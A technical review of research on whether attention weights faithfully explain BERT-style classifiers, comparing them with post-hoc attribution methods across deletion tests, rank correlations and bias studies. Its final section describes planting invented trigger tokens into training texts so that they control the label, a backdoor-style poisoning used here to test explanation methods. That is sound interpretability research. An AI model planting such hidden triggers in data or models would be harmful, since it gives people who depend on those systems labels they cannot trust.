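Clark and colleagues found attention heads in BERT that could move evidence for a label from a noun to a function word's vector. In one head, determiners such as "the" attended most to their noun 94% of the time. In another, prepositions attended most to their object 76% of the time.

In an experiment with 928 medical abstracts, *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* found that function words gained most of their information about the topic late in the network. In the early layers, determiners, pronouns and prepositions were much less useful than content words for identifying an abstract's specialty, but they improved sharply around layer 19 and almost caught up.

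A large weight on "of" in a late layer could therefore be reasonable. But the result concerns an average over all the function words in an abstract, and the vector at a single "of" may contain much less information. A classifier with attention also might not use the information, even though it is available. The experiment covered only bidirectional models. In a LLaMA-type model, the vector at "of" can't include anything from the noun that follows it.

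In some tasks, function words are themselves evidence. *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) trained an LSTM with attention to identify the native language of people writing in English on Reddit. At first, the words that received the most attention were nearly all names of countries, nationalities and languages, such as "sweden" and "greek". The classifier had learned that people often write about their own country. With ten possible languages, its accuracy was 52.5% on forums about Europe and 25.7% elsewhere.

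Kumar and colleagues then trained the network to discard information about the topic. The words with the most attention became "the", "in", "to" and "of". This makes sense because many learners find prepositions and articles hard, and their mistakes depend partly on their first language. A gradient method also ranked mainly function words highest, along with a few country names.

A classifier without attention provides better evidence. Using only function words, sequences of word classes and sentence length, it correctly identified the native language of 55.3% of essay writers, while random guessing among the eleven languages would get about 9% right. These features therefore carry information about a writer's native language, but the result doesn't show how much function words contributed.

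Training the classifier not to rely on topic raised its accuracy on essays about unfamiliar topics from 58.3% to 60.4%. On Reddit, the same training lowered accuracy outside the European forums to 22.9%. A heat map full of prepositions was plausible in both cases, although the training improved performance on new material only for the essays.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a fine-tuned BERT classifier labels the invented review "negative", and [CLS] gives "of" the most weight in the last layer. Deleting "of" wouldn't identify the cause, because it would also change the vectors at the other positions. The first three tests below therefore change only the value vector at "of" in the last layer and leave all the attention weights unchanged.

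| Change | What a result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Set the value vector to zero | If the prediction stays the same, the weight on "of" had little effect in this layer |
| Use the average value vector of "of" over many texts | If zero changes the prediction but the average doesn't, "of" serves as a constant |
| Use the value vector from a copy of the review with "charming" in place of "dull" | If the prediction moves towards "positive", the vector at "of" carried information from "dull" |
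| Replace "of" in the text with another preposition | If the prediction changes, the choice of preposition may itself be evidence |
| Keep the value vectors but use the attention weights from the "charming" copy | If the prediction moves towards "positive", the weights themselves may carry the label |
| Fine-tune the same pretrained BERT for an unrelated task and compare the weights on the same texts | If "of" gets a similar weight, the pattern probably comes from pretraining |

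Some of these results would need a second check. Different weights can change a prediction by selecting different evidence, so the fifth test is more convincing if the weight on [SEP], which every text contains, also differs between the two labels. The comparison with the average matters because zero vectors may be unlike anything in training. Disabling Puccetti and colleagues' outliers would be a poor substitute for the last test, since it damages the whole classifier.

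No published study seems to have carried out all these tests on one fine-tuned classifier. The tests would have to cover individual heads as well as their average, since "of" could be a sink in one head and hold information from "dull" in another. Testing only the last layer would also miss evidence that reached [CLS] in earlier layers.

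## How attention compares with post-hoc methods in faithfulness tests

When researchers test explanations of transformer classifiers by removing words, raw attention weights usually do better than a random ranking but worse than the best post-hoc methods. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compared attention, SHAP and several combinations of attention with gradients on BERT. SHAP did best overall, and rankings from attention weights alone were mostly the weakest. But one method that multiplies attention weights by gradients came close to SHAP with far less computation.

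### Gradient-weighted attention and SHAP

SHAP has to run the classifier on many different groups of words. Eggen and colleagues keep its Shapley formula, but the payoff for each group comes from attention weights and gradients instead of the classifier's prediction. They first average over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$M_k=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{lh}\odot\text{ReLU}\big(G_k^{lh}\big)$$

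$A^{lh}$ is the attention map of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $G_k^{lh}$ contains the gradients of label $k$'s score with respect to those weights. ReLU sets negative gradients to zero. The payoff for a group of words $S$ is the sum of their entries in the [CLS] row:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}M_{k,\text{CLS},i}$$

In the earlier one-head example, attention times gradient was 0.06 for "of", 0.60 for "dull" and −0.05 for "film", which ReLU turns into 0. Adding "dull" to any group of words raises the payoff by 0.60. A Shapley value is an average of such increases, so the game leaves the score for "dull" at 0.60. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that this version only rescales the original products. They also tried payoffs based on the attention between pairs of words. The game does change the scores in that case, but these versions did worse.

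The tests used BERT classifiers for short film-review sentences (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News). The researchers masked the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens for comprehensiveness, and masked all the others for sufficiency. In the table, "attention from [CLS]" is an average over all layers and heads.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): SST-2 | IMDb | AG News | Sufficiency (lower is better): SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
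|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.296 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 | 0.191 | 0.229 | 0.201 |
| Attention from [CLS] × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.160 |

Raw attention closes 43% to 68% of the gap between a random ranking and SHAP, depending on the dataset and measure. Gradient-weighted attention closes at least 76% of the gap in every case, and on SST-2 its difference from SHAP is within the margin of error.

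The improvement seems to depend about as much on using the [CLS] row of the attention map as on including the gradient. Grad-SAM uses the same products but sums them over all positions instead of only [CLS], and on IMDb its comprehensiveness was lower than that of raw attention from [CLS].

SHAP's low comprehensiveness on IMDb may be partly because the researchers ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, which puts words that count strongly against the label near the top. Suppose SHAP gives "charming" a score of −0.40 in a review labelled "negative". The test removes "charming" early, and the classifier becomes more certain of "negative", which lowers SHAP's comprehensiveness. The gradient-weighted method avoids this problem because it has no negative scores. The problem probably lowers SHAP's result most on long reviews, which often mix praise and criticism. Ranking SHAP's scores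 by sign as well as size would be fairer.

For sentences of up to 15 tokens, Eggen and colleagues could also compute exact Shapley values from the classifier's predictions. These had a comprehensiveness of 0.215, compared with 0.216 for SHAP, 0.209 for gradient-weighted attention and 0.132 for raw attention. So sampling error did not lower SHAP's comprehensiveness on these short texts.

Methods with similar scores can produce different top words. For "complete lack of originality, cleverness or even visible effort", the gradient-weighted method's top words were "lack", "complete" and "of", while SHAP's were "lack", "or" and "even". Attention is evidently not the only method that ranks function words near the top.

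### Contrasting a text with reference texts

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, start from AttCAT, the earlier method that combines token vectors with gradients and attention weights. They argue that the vectors also contain features unrelated to the label, which distort the scores. Their remedy is to subtract the vector from a reference text that clearly doesn't have the label:

$$I_R(x)_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\alpha_i^{l}\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i^l}\cdot\big(A_i^l-R_i^l\big)\right)$$

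Here $A_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $R_i^l$ is the corresponding vector for the reference text, and $\hat\alpha_i^l$ is the token's average attention weight. The gradient is of the score for label $c$.

The subtraction can change which word scores highest, as an invented example shows. A classifier labels "It is very slow" negative, and "is" and "slow" have equal attention weights and the same gradient, (1, 1). The vector at "is" is (3.0, 0.1) and the vector at "slow" is (2.0, 0.9), so without a reference "is" scores 3.1 and "slow" scores 2.9. In a positive reference text, the vectors at the same positions are (2.9, −0.1) and (1.9, −0.8). Subtracting them first changes the scores to 0.3 for "is" and 1.8 for "slow". The first component of each vector is large in both texts, so it is weak evidence about the label.

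For each class, Han and colleagues store 30 reference texts for which the classifier puts the probability of the target label below 0.001. Each reference produces its own map. They then delete each map's top words one at a time, record how far the probability falls, and average only the maps that score at least one standard deviation above the mean.

The evaluation removed the top-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens and measured the area under the curve of the drop in probability. The table gives the results for BERT, where higher is better.

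| Method | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.300 |
| Relevance propagation (full LRP) | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Relevance of attention weights × gradient | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.347 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 | 0.289 |
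| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 | 0.434 |

AttCAT beats raw attention on every dataset, by margins ranging from 0.02 on AG News to 0.31 on IMDb. Rollout does worse than raw attention on three datasets, so combining the layers doesn't reliably help. Full LRP does worse than raw attention on all five, so conserving the total score from layer to layer doesn't guarantee a good ranking of the words. Sarpong and Commey credit relevance propagation with this property, which attention lacks.

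Contrast-CAT's large lead should be discounted because the method chooses its maps with a deletion test and is then evaluated with one. In Han and colleagues' own ablation, Contrast-CAT averaged 0.696 across the four review datasets with the selection step and 0.556 without it. The next-best method, TIS, which masks groups of tokens and measures the output, averaged 0.534. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from the selection step, with a modest improvement from the contrast itself.

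Raw attention came closer to AttCAT when Han and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked words first. If a ranking is good, removing these words should barely change the prediction. The average fall on the four review datasets was 0.158 for raw attention and 0.116 for AttCAT, a much smaller gap than when the highest-ranked words were removed first. Attention may be better at identifying unimportant words than important ones.

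In the same tests on other transformers, raw attention was further behind AttCAT on DistilBERT, but on GPT-2 it did better on SST-2 (0.303 compared with 0.221) and IMDb (0.163 compared with 0.043). However, I would not rely on the attention figures for GPT-2 or Llama-2.

Raw attention and rollout have identical scores to three decimals on all five datasets for Llama-2 and on four of the five for GPT-2. Two different calculations should rarely match this closely. The code may have read the attention weights from the first token, as it would for BERT's [CLS]. In Llama-2 and GPT-2, the first token can attend only to itself, so both methods would give every other token zero weight.

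### What LIME and gradients measure in a one-layer model

These experiments show that attention usually ranks words less well, but not why. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* works out the reason mathematically for a small classifier, trained on IMDb, with one layer of several attention heads. The model has no residual connections and no feed-forward network. For a single head, its score is

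$$f(x)=W_\ell\sum_t\alpha_t v_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight that [CLS] gives to token $t$, $v_t$ is the token's value vector, and $W_\ell$ is the output layer. A score above zero means "positive". With several heads, the model averages their scores.

The gradient of this score with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\;W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)\,W_k^{\top}q$$

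where $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $q$ is the [CLS] query, and $d$ is the length of a key. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value vector. The second arises because changing the token also changes its key, and with it the attention weight. This matters only if the token's value vector affects the score differently from the average one.

LIME replaces random words with a marker for unknown words. For a long text and many altered copies, its coefficient for a word that occurs once at position $t$ is approximately

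$$\beta\approx\tfrac32\,W_\ell\big(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\big)$$

where $v_{h,t}$ is the marker's value vector at that position and $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the weight it would get if every token were a marker. LIME therefore compares what the word contributes with what its replacement would contribute. On a review of 99 tokens, the formula closely matched LIME's actual output.

The invented review with "of", "dull" and "film" is far too short for the approximation to hold, but it illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose $W_\ell v_t$ is 0.05 for "of", −2 for "dull" and 0.1 for the marker. The attention weights are 0.60 for "of" and 0.30 for "dull", and the marker would get one third. Then "of" contributes 0.03, "dull" −0.60 and the marker about 0.03. Under the approximation, LIME's coefficients are about 0 for "of" and −0.95 for "dull".

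Attention ranks "of" first because it leaves out $W_\ell v_t$. That quantity also determines the sign of each token's contribution, so the attention map can't show that "dull" counts against "positive".

The paper's example is a film review in which every method gives "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input mark it as negative. The average and maximum attention weights both rank "popular" as the most important word, while the other methods do not. The example illustrates well that attention weights have no sign, but it can't establish which of the two words mattered more to the classifier without a test that deletes them.

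The formulas also help explain why gradient-weighted attention did so well against SHAP. In this model, the gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $W_\ell v_t$, so attention times gradient equals $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, the main term in LIME's coefficient. Anyone using such a classifier could display that product directly. In BERT the correspondence is much looser because later layers and residual connections come between most attention weights and the output.

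### Whether the sign matches the effect

The test that Liu and colleagues used to check the direction of attention scores is called the faithfulness violation test. For the item $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, $w(x^*)$, it compares the sign of the score with the fall in the predicted label's probability:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

The explanation fails if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For example, suppose "charming" has the highest attention weight in a review labelled "negative", and removing it raises the probability of that label from 0.90 to 0.94. The weight is positive but $\Delta C$ is −0.04, so the explanation fails. Liu and colleagues averaged the results of deleting the item, masking it, and setting its attention weight to zero.

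Their ablation showed that multiplying attention by the gradient corrects most of these failures. Their averages over all datasets also include other post-hoc methods. The simpler models below are mostly LSTMs and convolutional networks for text, and the transformers answer questions about images.

| Method | Failures, simpler models | Comprehensiveness, simpler models | Failures, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
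|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.060 | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.248 | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.370 | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.359 | 0.287 | 0.127 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | – | 0.212 | 0.318 |

On the transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores at identifying which way each part of the input pushed the prediction. Yet its comprehensiveness was slightly higher than that of integrated gradients, so a method can find influential parts of the input without showing the direction of their effect. Using all the layers gave much better results on both measures.

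The test counts a tiny effect in the wrong direction as a full failure. When an item has almost no effect, the sign of $\Delta C$ is nearly random, so a failure rate near one half may mean that the top item hardly mattered, not that it strongly opposed the prediction. Reporting the average size of the wrong-way effects would distinguish these cases. The transformer results also need to be repeated on text classifiers, which have a similar number of layers but take words as input instead of image regions.

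### Computing cost

Attention's clearest advantage is that the classifier calculates the weights anyway. The table shows what each method needs in order to explain one prediction.

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Raw attention or rollout | One forward pass |
| Attention × gradient | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | A forward and a backward pass for each step from the baseline |
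| Leave-one-out | One forward pass per token, plus one for the original text |
| LIME or SHAP | Usually hundreds or thousands of forward passes |

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) timed LIME and SHAP on BERT classifiers. An explanation took 5.67 seconds for a text of about 10 words with 256 altered copies, and 113 seconds for a text of about 30 words with 8,192 copies. These timings are only a rough guide, since a RoBERTa model with twice as many layers took just 74 seconds for the longer text.

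They did not time attention. Contrast-CAT took 2.1 seconds per SST-2 sentence using stored references, compared with 22.7 seconds for TIS. These figures come from different computers and settings, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

PLEX is meant to give the results of LIME or SHAP with less computation. It trains a small network to predict their scores from the classifier's final vectors, and then explains a text in about half a second on BERT. It doesn't use attention weights. Rahulamathavan and colleagues needed one to three hours to prepare the training data for each task and about six more to train the network, so PLEX saves time only when many explanations are needed.

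A few seconds of computing per prediction would rarely matter to a hospital checking one patient's classification, but it would matter to a company explaining millions of predictions. Even then, saving computing time is a weak reason to prefer raw attention over gradient-weighted attention, which needs only one extra backward pass and was much more faithful in Eggen and colleagues' tests.

### How far the ranking holds

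The gap between attention and post-hoc methods depends heavily on the post-hoc method. Raw attention scored well below SHAP on all three of Eggen and colleagues' datasets. In Wang and colleagues' tests of ordinary BERT, raw attention scored more than 20 points below LIME in comprehensiveness on news topics and film reviews, but 5 points above it on hate speech.

Attention often outperforms integrated gradients. It needed fewer deletions on all five tasks in Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests of ordinarily trained transformers, and rollout beat integrated gradients on both of You and colleagues' datasets. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) instead found integrated gradients the most faithful of three methods for DistilBERT on SST-2, while rollout often highlighted [CLS], stopwords and punctuation. But he judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words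 plausibly influenced the prediction and gave no deletion scores, so his result is better evidence about plausibility than about faithfulness.

None of these studies compares all the main methods on the same deletion test. Eggen and colleagues included SHAP but not LIME, integrated gradients or AttCAT. Han and colleagues included AttCAT but not SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients, and they had no random ranking as a baseline. *Learning to Explain* compared raw attention, rollout, AttCAT, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP on the same BERT classifiers, but it scored them by agreement with human rationales, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

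Researchers could settle the order by running raw attention, gradient-weighted attention, AttCAT, relevance propagation, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP on the same fine-tuned classifiers. They should report results for several ways of reducing the attention maps, because the choice of row changed the gradient-weighted scores so much. When ranking words, they should keep the signs of any signed scores. They should also state how many altered copies LIME and SHAP receive, and use enough that adding more would not change the result.

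Methods that use deletions to choose their explanations, such as Contrast-CAT and Optimus, belong in a separate group. The classifiers should also be fine-tuned on text with masked words, so that a fall in probability is less likely to reflect unfamiliar input. Several training runs per task would show whether differences as small as AttCAT's 0.02 lead on AG News are due to chance.

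## Whether the tests and the post-hoc methods are a fair standard

Researchers have judged attention weights mainly by comparing them with post-hoc scores and by removing the words with the highest weights. A bad result counts against attention only if the method or test behind it is reliable. Both have faults, which weaken some of the evidence against attention without showing that attention is faithful.

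### The argument for input attribution

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova start from the purpose of an explanation, which in most papers in the dispute is to find the words that mattered most to a prediction. The intended reader is usually the model's developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Bastings and Filippova see no good argument for using attention for that purpose and reader, because an attention weight describes only one step of the calculation, while gradients, relevance propagation and word removal take account of all of it, from the input vectors to the output. They also find it odd to test attention by its agreement with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them as the explanation.

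That last point is hard to answer, but the argument establishes only that post-hoc methods are designed for the right task. A method designed to score words can still score them badly. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method, and they acknowledge that some are unreliable. They also accept that attention may suit other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster.

### Disagreement among post-hoc methods

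In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison using newer post-hoc methods and added a transformer, DistilBERT. One of the methods, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations with those for a reference text and passes the differences back to the input. Two others, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, estimate SHAP values, the first building on integrated gradients and the second on DeepLIFT. For attention, Neely and colleagues used raw weights in the LSTM and rollout in DistilBERT. The table gives the average Kendall's τ between pairs of rankings on two sentiment tasks.

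| Pair of methods | LSTM, film reviews | LSTM, sentences | DistilBERT, film reviews | DistilBERT, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
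| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

For the LSTM, the post-hoc methods largely agree with each other and attention is the outlier, which supports Jain and Wallace. For DistilBERT, hardly any of the methods agree. On film reviews, attention rollout agrees with DeepLIFT better than any two post-hoc methods agree with each other, apart from pairs where one builds on the other. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which estimate the same quantity, give almost unrelated rankings. A low correlation with one of these methods is therefore weak evidence about the faithfulness of attention in a transformer.

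τ may overstate the disagreement, because it counts every pair of words, including neutral words whose order hardly matters. In one example, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01. The same weakness affects Jain and Wallace's correlations.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. This seems right for transformers. They suggest that people instead check whether explanations match their intuitions about the task, but that would replace a poor test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility. Their other proposal, to build artificial data with one correct ranking, is more promising.

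### Preferences for words and positions

Post-hoc methods may favour uninformative words, as people complain attention does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on texts where no word is informative. In one dataset, each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, made up of "table", "the" and periods. A second dataset used periods and commas, and a third used many punctuation marks. The labels were random, so BERT and the newer ModernBERT could do no better than chance.

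For six post-hoc methods, they recorded which token received the highest score in each test text, over ten training runs. They then measured three things:

- the distance between this distribution and an even spread over positions or kinds of token
- how much the distribution varied between training runs
- how far each method's distribution was from those of the other methods.

The table gives the first measure, averaged over the six methods. It is 0 for an even spread and can't exceed 1.

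| Dataset | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Lexical bias, BERT | Lexical bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and periods | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Periods and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Many punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias. On periods and commas, it scored 0.66 for ModernBERT and strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients selected tokens more evenly across positions but selected periods more often than commas.

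Kamp and colleagues describe a trade-off between position bias and lexical bias. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had less lexical bias in 15 of 18. A comparison of only two models doesn't establish that reducing one bias tends to increase the other.

Some of the bias may also come from the classifiers. Even with random labels, a classifier may become slightly sensitive to the first token, and a method that ranks that token first is then correct. The third measure partly addresses this objection. If the classifier were the only source of bias, all the methods should show the same preferences, but their preferences differ.

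On the dataset with many punctuation marks, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, including the plain gradient. This may be the right result, since no single token had much effect on the prediction, but it means the two measures couldn't distinguish a biased ranking from an unbiased one.

In a second experiment, both classifiers recognised texts that describe causes and effects with F1 scores above 0.98. For ModernBERT, the top words from integrated gradients included determiners and punctuation as well as verbs such as "changed". The methods also picked more function words and punctuation in texts without causal statements, where no word signals the label. The study didn't test attention, so it can't show whether attention is more or less biased than these methods.

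### Additive scores and the softmax

LIME and SHAP give each word a single number, and people tend to read these numbers as amounts that add up to the prediction. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers cannot work this way for all texts. In an additive classifier, the score for a text $t$ would be

$$F(t)=b+\sum_i w(t_i)$$

where $w(t_i)$ is the fixed contribution of each token. If "perfect" contributes 1, then "perfect perfect perfect" must score 2 more than "perfect".

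The proof uses a transformer without information about word positions, so all copies of "perfect" have the same value vector $v$. Because the softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, a head's output is $\sum_i\alpha_i v=v$. The next layer therefore receives identical vectors and the same argument applies, which makes the final score the same for any number of copies. The only additive functions such a transformer can represent are constants and functions of the first token alone.

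Real transformers do encode positions, so in principle they could count the copies of a repeated word. The paper argues that they are unlikely to learn this, because they would have to undo the softmax for a huge number of possible texts. When the researchers trained ordinary transformers on artificial texts with an additive rule, repeating "perfect" hardly changed the output.

The theorem doesn't show that LIME fails on a particular review. LIME often replaces words with a marker, which keeps the length the same, and it needs to be accurate only for texts close to the original. The softmax still causes difficulties for these texts because hiding one word changes the weights of the others.

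As an alternative, the paper proposes SLALOM, a simple model fitted to a trained classifier's outputs. It gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j\exp(s(t_j))}$$

The score $F$ is the log odds of "positive", so a score below zero means the prediction is "negative". A token's value is the score of a text containing only that token, and its importance determines how much the token counts when others are present.

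Suppose the importances of "of", "dull" and "film" are 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2, which gives weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If their values are 0.1, −3 and 0.2, the score is −0.82. Without "of", the weights of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the score falls to −2.20. So "of" adds almost nothing to the score directly but greatly weakens the effect of "dull". A single number for "of" would not show these two effects separately.

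In the paper's own example of a film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

SLALOM predicted the effect of removing up to ten random tokens with as much as 70% less error than the next best method. But its combined score ranked words no better than SHAP in a deletion test on film reviews, where both averaged 0.032 over three transformers (lower is better). An additive method can evidently rank words well even if its numbers don't add up to the prediction. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to read SHAP scores as exact amounts, but a weaker reason to reject SHAP's ranking as a comparison for attention.

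The combined score, $v\exp(s)$, also loses some of the information in the two numbers. The paper presents it as proportional to the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence, but differentiating the paper's formula gives $\alpha_i(v_i-F)$, which also depends on the total score, $F$. In the example, "of" has a small combined score, although removing the word more than doubles the size of the prediction's score.

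Results from SLALOM give little support to attention as an explanation. SLALOM's importance score plays the same role as an attention score, and on film reviews it had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the word weights of a simple word-counting classifier, compared with 0.64 for SLALOM's value score. This fits the view that attention weights need to be combined with information about what each token contributes.

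### Faults of removal tests

Removal tests can produce texts unlike the training data, a problem that also motivates the validity condition for self-explaining models. The way of removing part of the input can also change which explanation method looks best.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen showed this with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026). They hid the regions of each image, highest-ranked first, and measured the area under the classifier's confidence curve, which should be low for a faithful ranking. When they painted the regions black, a random order scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the test barely distinguished them. When they instead blocked attention to the regions inside the transformer, the random order scored 0.512 and the best method 0.336.

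Poolpol and colleagues also found that gradient methods gain an advantage from being given the class to explain. With attention blocked, gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.336, compared with 0.413 for ordinary rollout (lower is better). When they averaged the gradient-weighted maps over all the classes, the score rose to 0.409, almost the same as for ordinary rollout. Attention may therefore be nearly as good as gradient methods at finding regions that matter to some class, but this doesn't justify presenting an attention heat map as an explanation of one particular label. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the experiment needs repeating with text.

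In other tests, the result depends on how many words an explanation keeps as well as on its quality. In "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a word's score is the probability of removing or keeping it. A method that gives generally higher scores therefore keeps more words in the sufficiency test, which makes it easier to preserve the prediction. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked second of eight in sufficiency, while last-layer attention kept 17 and ranked second from last.

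Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, published a correction in January 2026. They raise all of a method's scores $s_i$ for a text of $m$ words to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the share of words that every method should keep on average. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would keep 60% of the words. With $\alpha$ at about 2.65, they become 0.55, 0.26 and 0.09, which keep 30%. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

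The correction changed the ranking considerably. On the sufficiency test with film reviews, random scores now came last for both models tested, Llama and Mistral, and raw attention came first for one and second for the other.

Attention did less well on comprehensiveness. On film-review sentences, it did worse than random scores for both models, and for one model random scores beat all eight methods. Either every method failed on that task or the corrected test still has a fault. One possible fault is that the test replaces word vectors with zeros, which the model may never have seen. Huang and Chan tested general language models that answer prompts, so results might differ for a fine-tuned classifier.

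Their correction isn't needed for tests that remove a fixed share of the tokens, such as Eggen and colleagues' comparison of attention with SHAP. But in those tests the model still calculates new attention weights for the altered text, so the result also depends on weights that weren't in the original heat map. A second version of Huang and Chan's test keeps the original weights fixed.

### Attention maps for a student model

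In the March 2026 translation study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, a teacher's attention maps were among the most helpful to a student model. The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation with two teachers, Marian-MT and the larger mBART. Value zeroing scores a token by setting its value vector to zero and measuring the change in another position's vector.

| Teacher, and how the map entered the student | No map | Attention | Value zeroing | Integrated gradients |
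|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian-MT, multiplied into the encoder's attention | 25.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| Marian-MT, added to the encoder's attention | 25.8 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 33.6 |
| mBART, multiplied into the encoder's attention | 26.1 | 39.0 | 51.4 | 28.8 |
| mBART, added to the encoder's attention | 26.1 | 25.0 | 43.4 | 26.0 |
| Marian-MT, multiplied into the attention from translation to source | 25.8 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 28.5 |

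The test probably favours maps that look like attention. With Marian-MT as the teacher, the student's BLEU score correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with how well another transformer could reproduce the three highest-scored source tokens for each translated token.

Ease of copying can't be the whole explanation, though. mBART's attention maps were the easiest to copy but helped less than value zeroing, probably because they put so much weight on the last source token. The maps also had to contain useful information, since random maps lowered BLEU to 23.0.

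The researchers' choices may also have hurt the gradient methods. They took most gradient scores from the first layer and discarded the signs, but averaged attention over all layers. A gradient method applied to the encoder's last layer reached 37.7, more than integrated gradients. A fairer comparison would reduce every map to the same format, such as an unweighted list of three source words for each translated word, and give the list to the student as ordinary input. Even then, a translation task rewards matching words between two languages, which a text classifier doesn't have to do.

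### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested post-hoc methods on classifiers by inserting invented tokens into copies of real texts and letting those tokens determine the label. They therefore knew which tokens the methods should identify. In the simplest version, one token labels the text negative and another labels it positive. In a second version, the token counts only if another inserted token is present. In a third, the label depends on the order of two tokens.

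They mixed these texts with the original training data and checked that the classifier had learned the shortcut. On new texts with planted tokens, its accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for a classifier trained without such tokens. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film-review sentences. "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector at each token.

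| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: order | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

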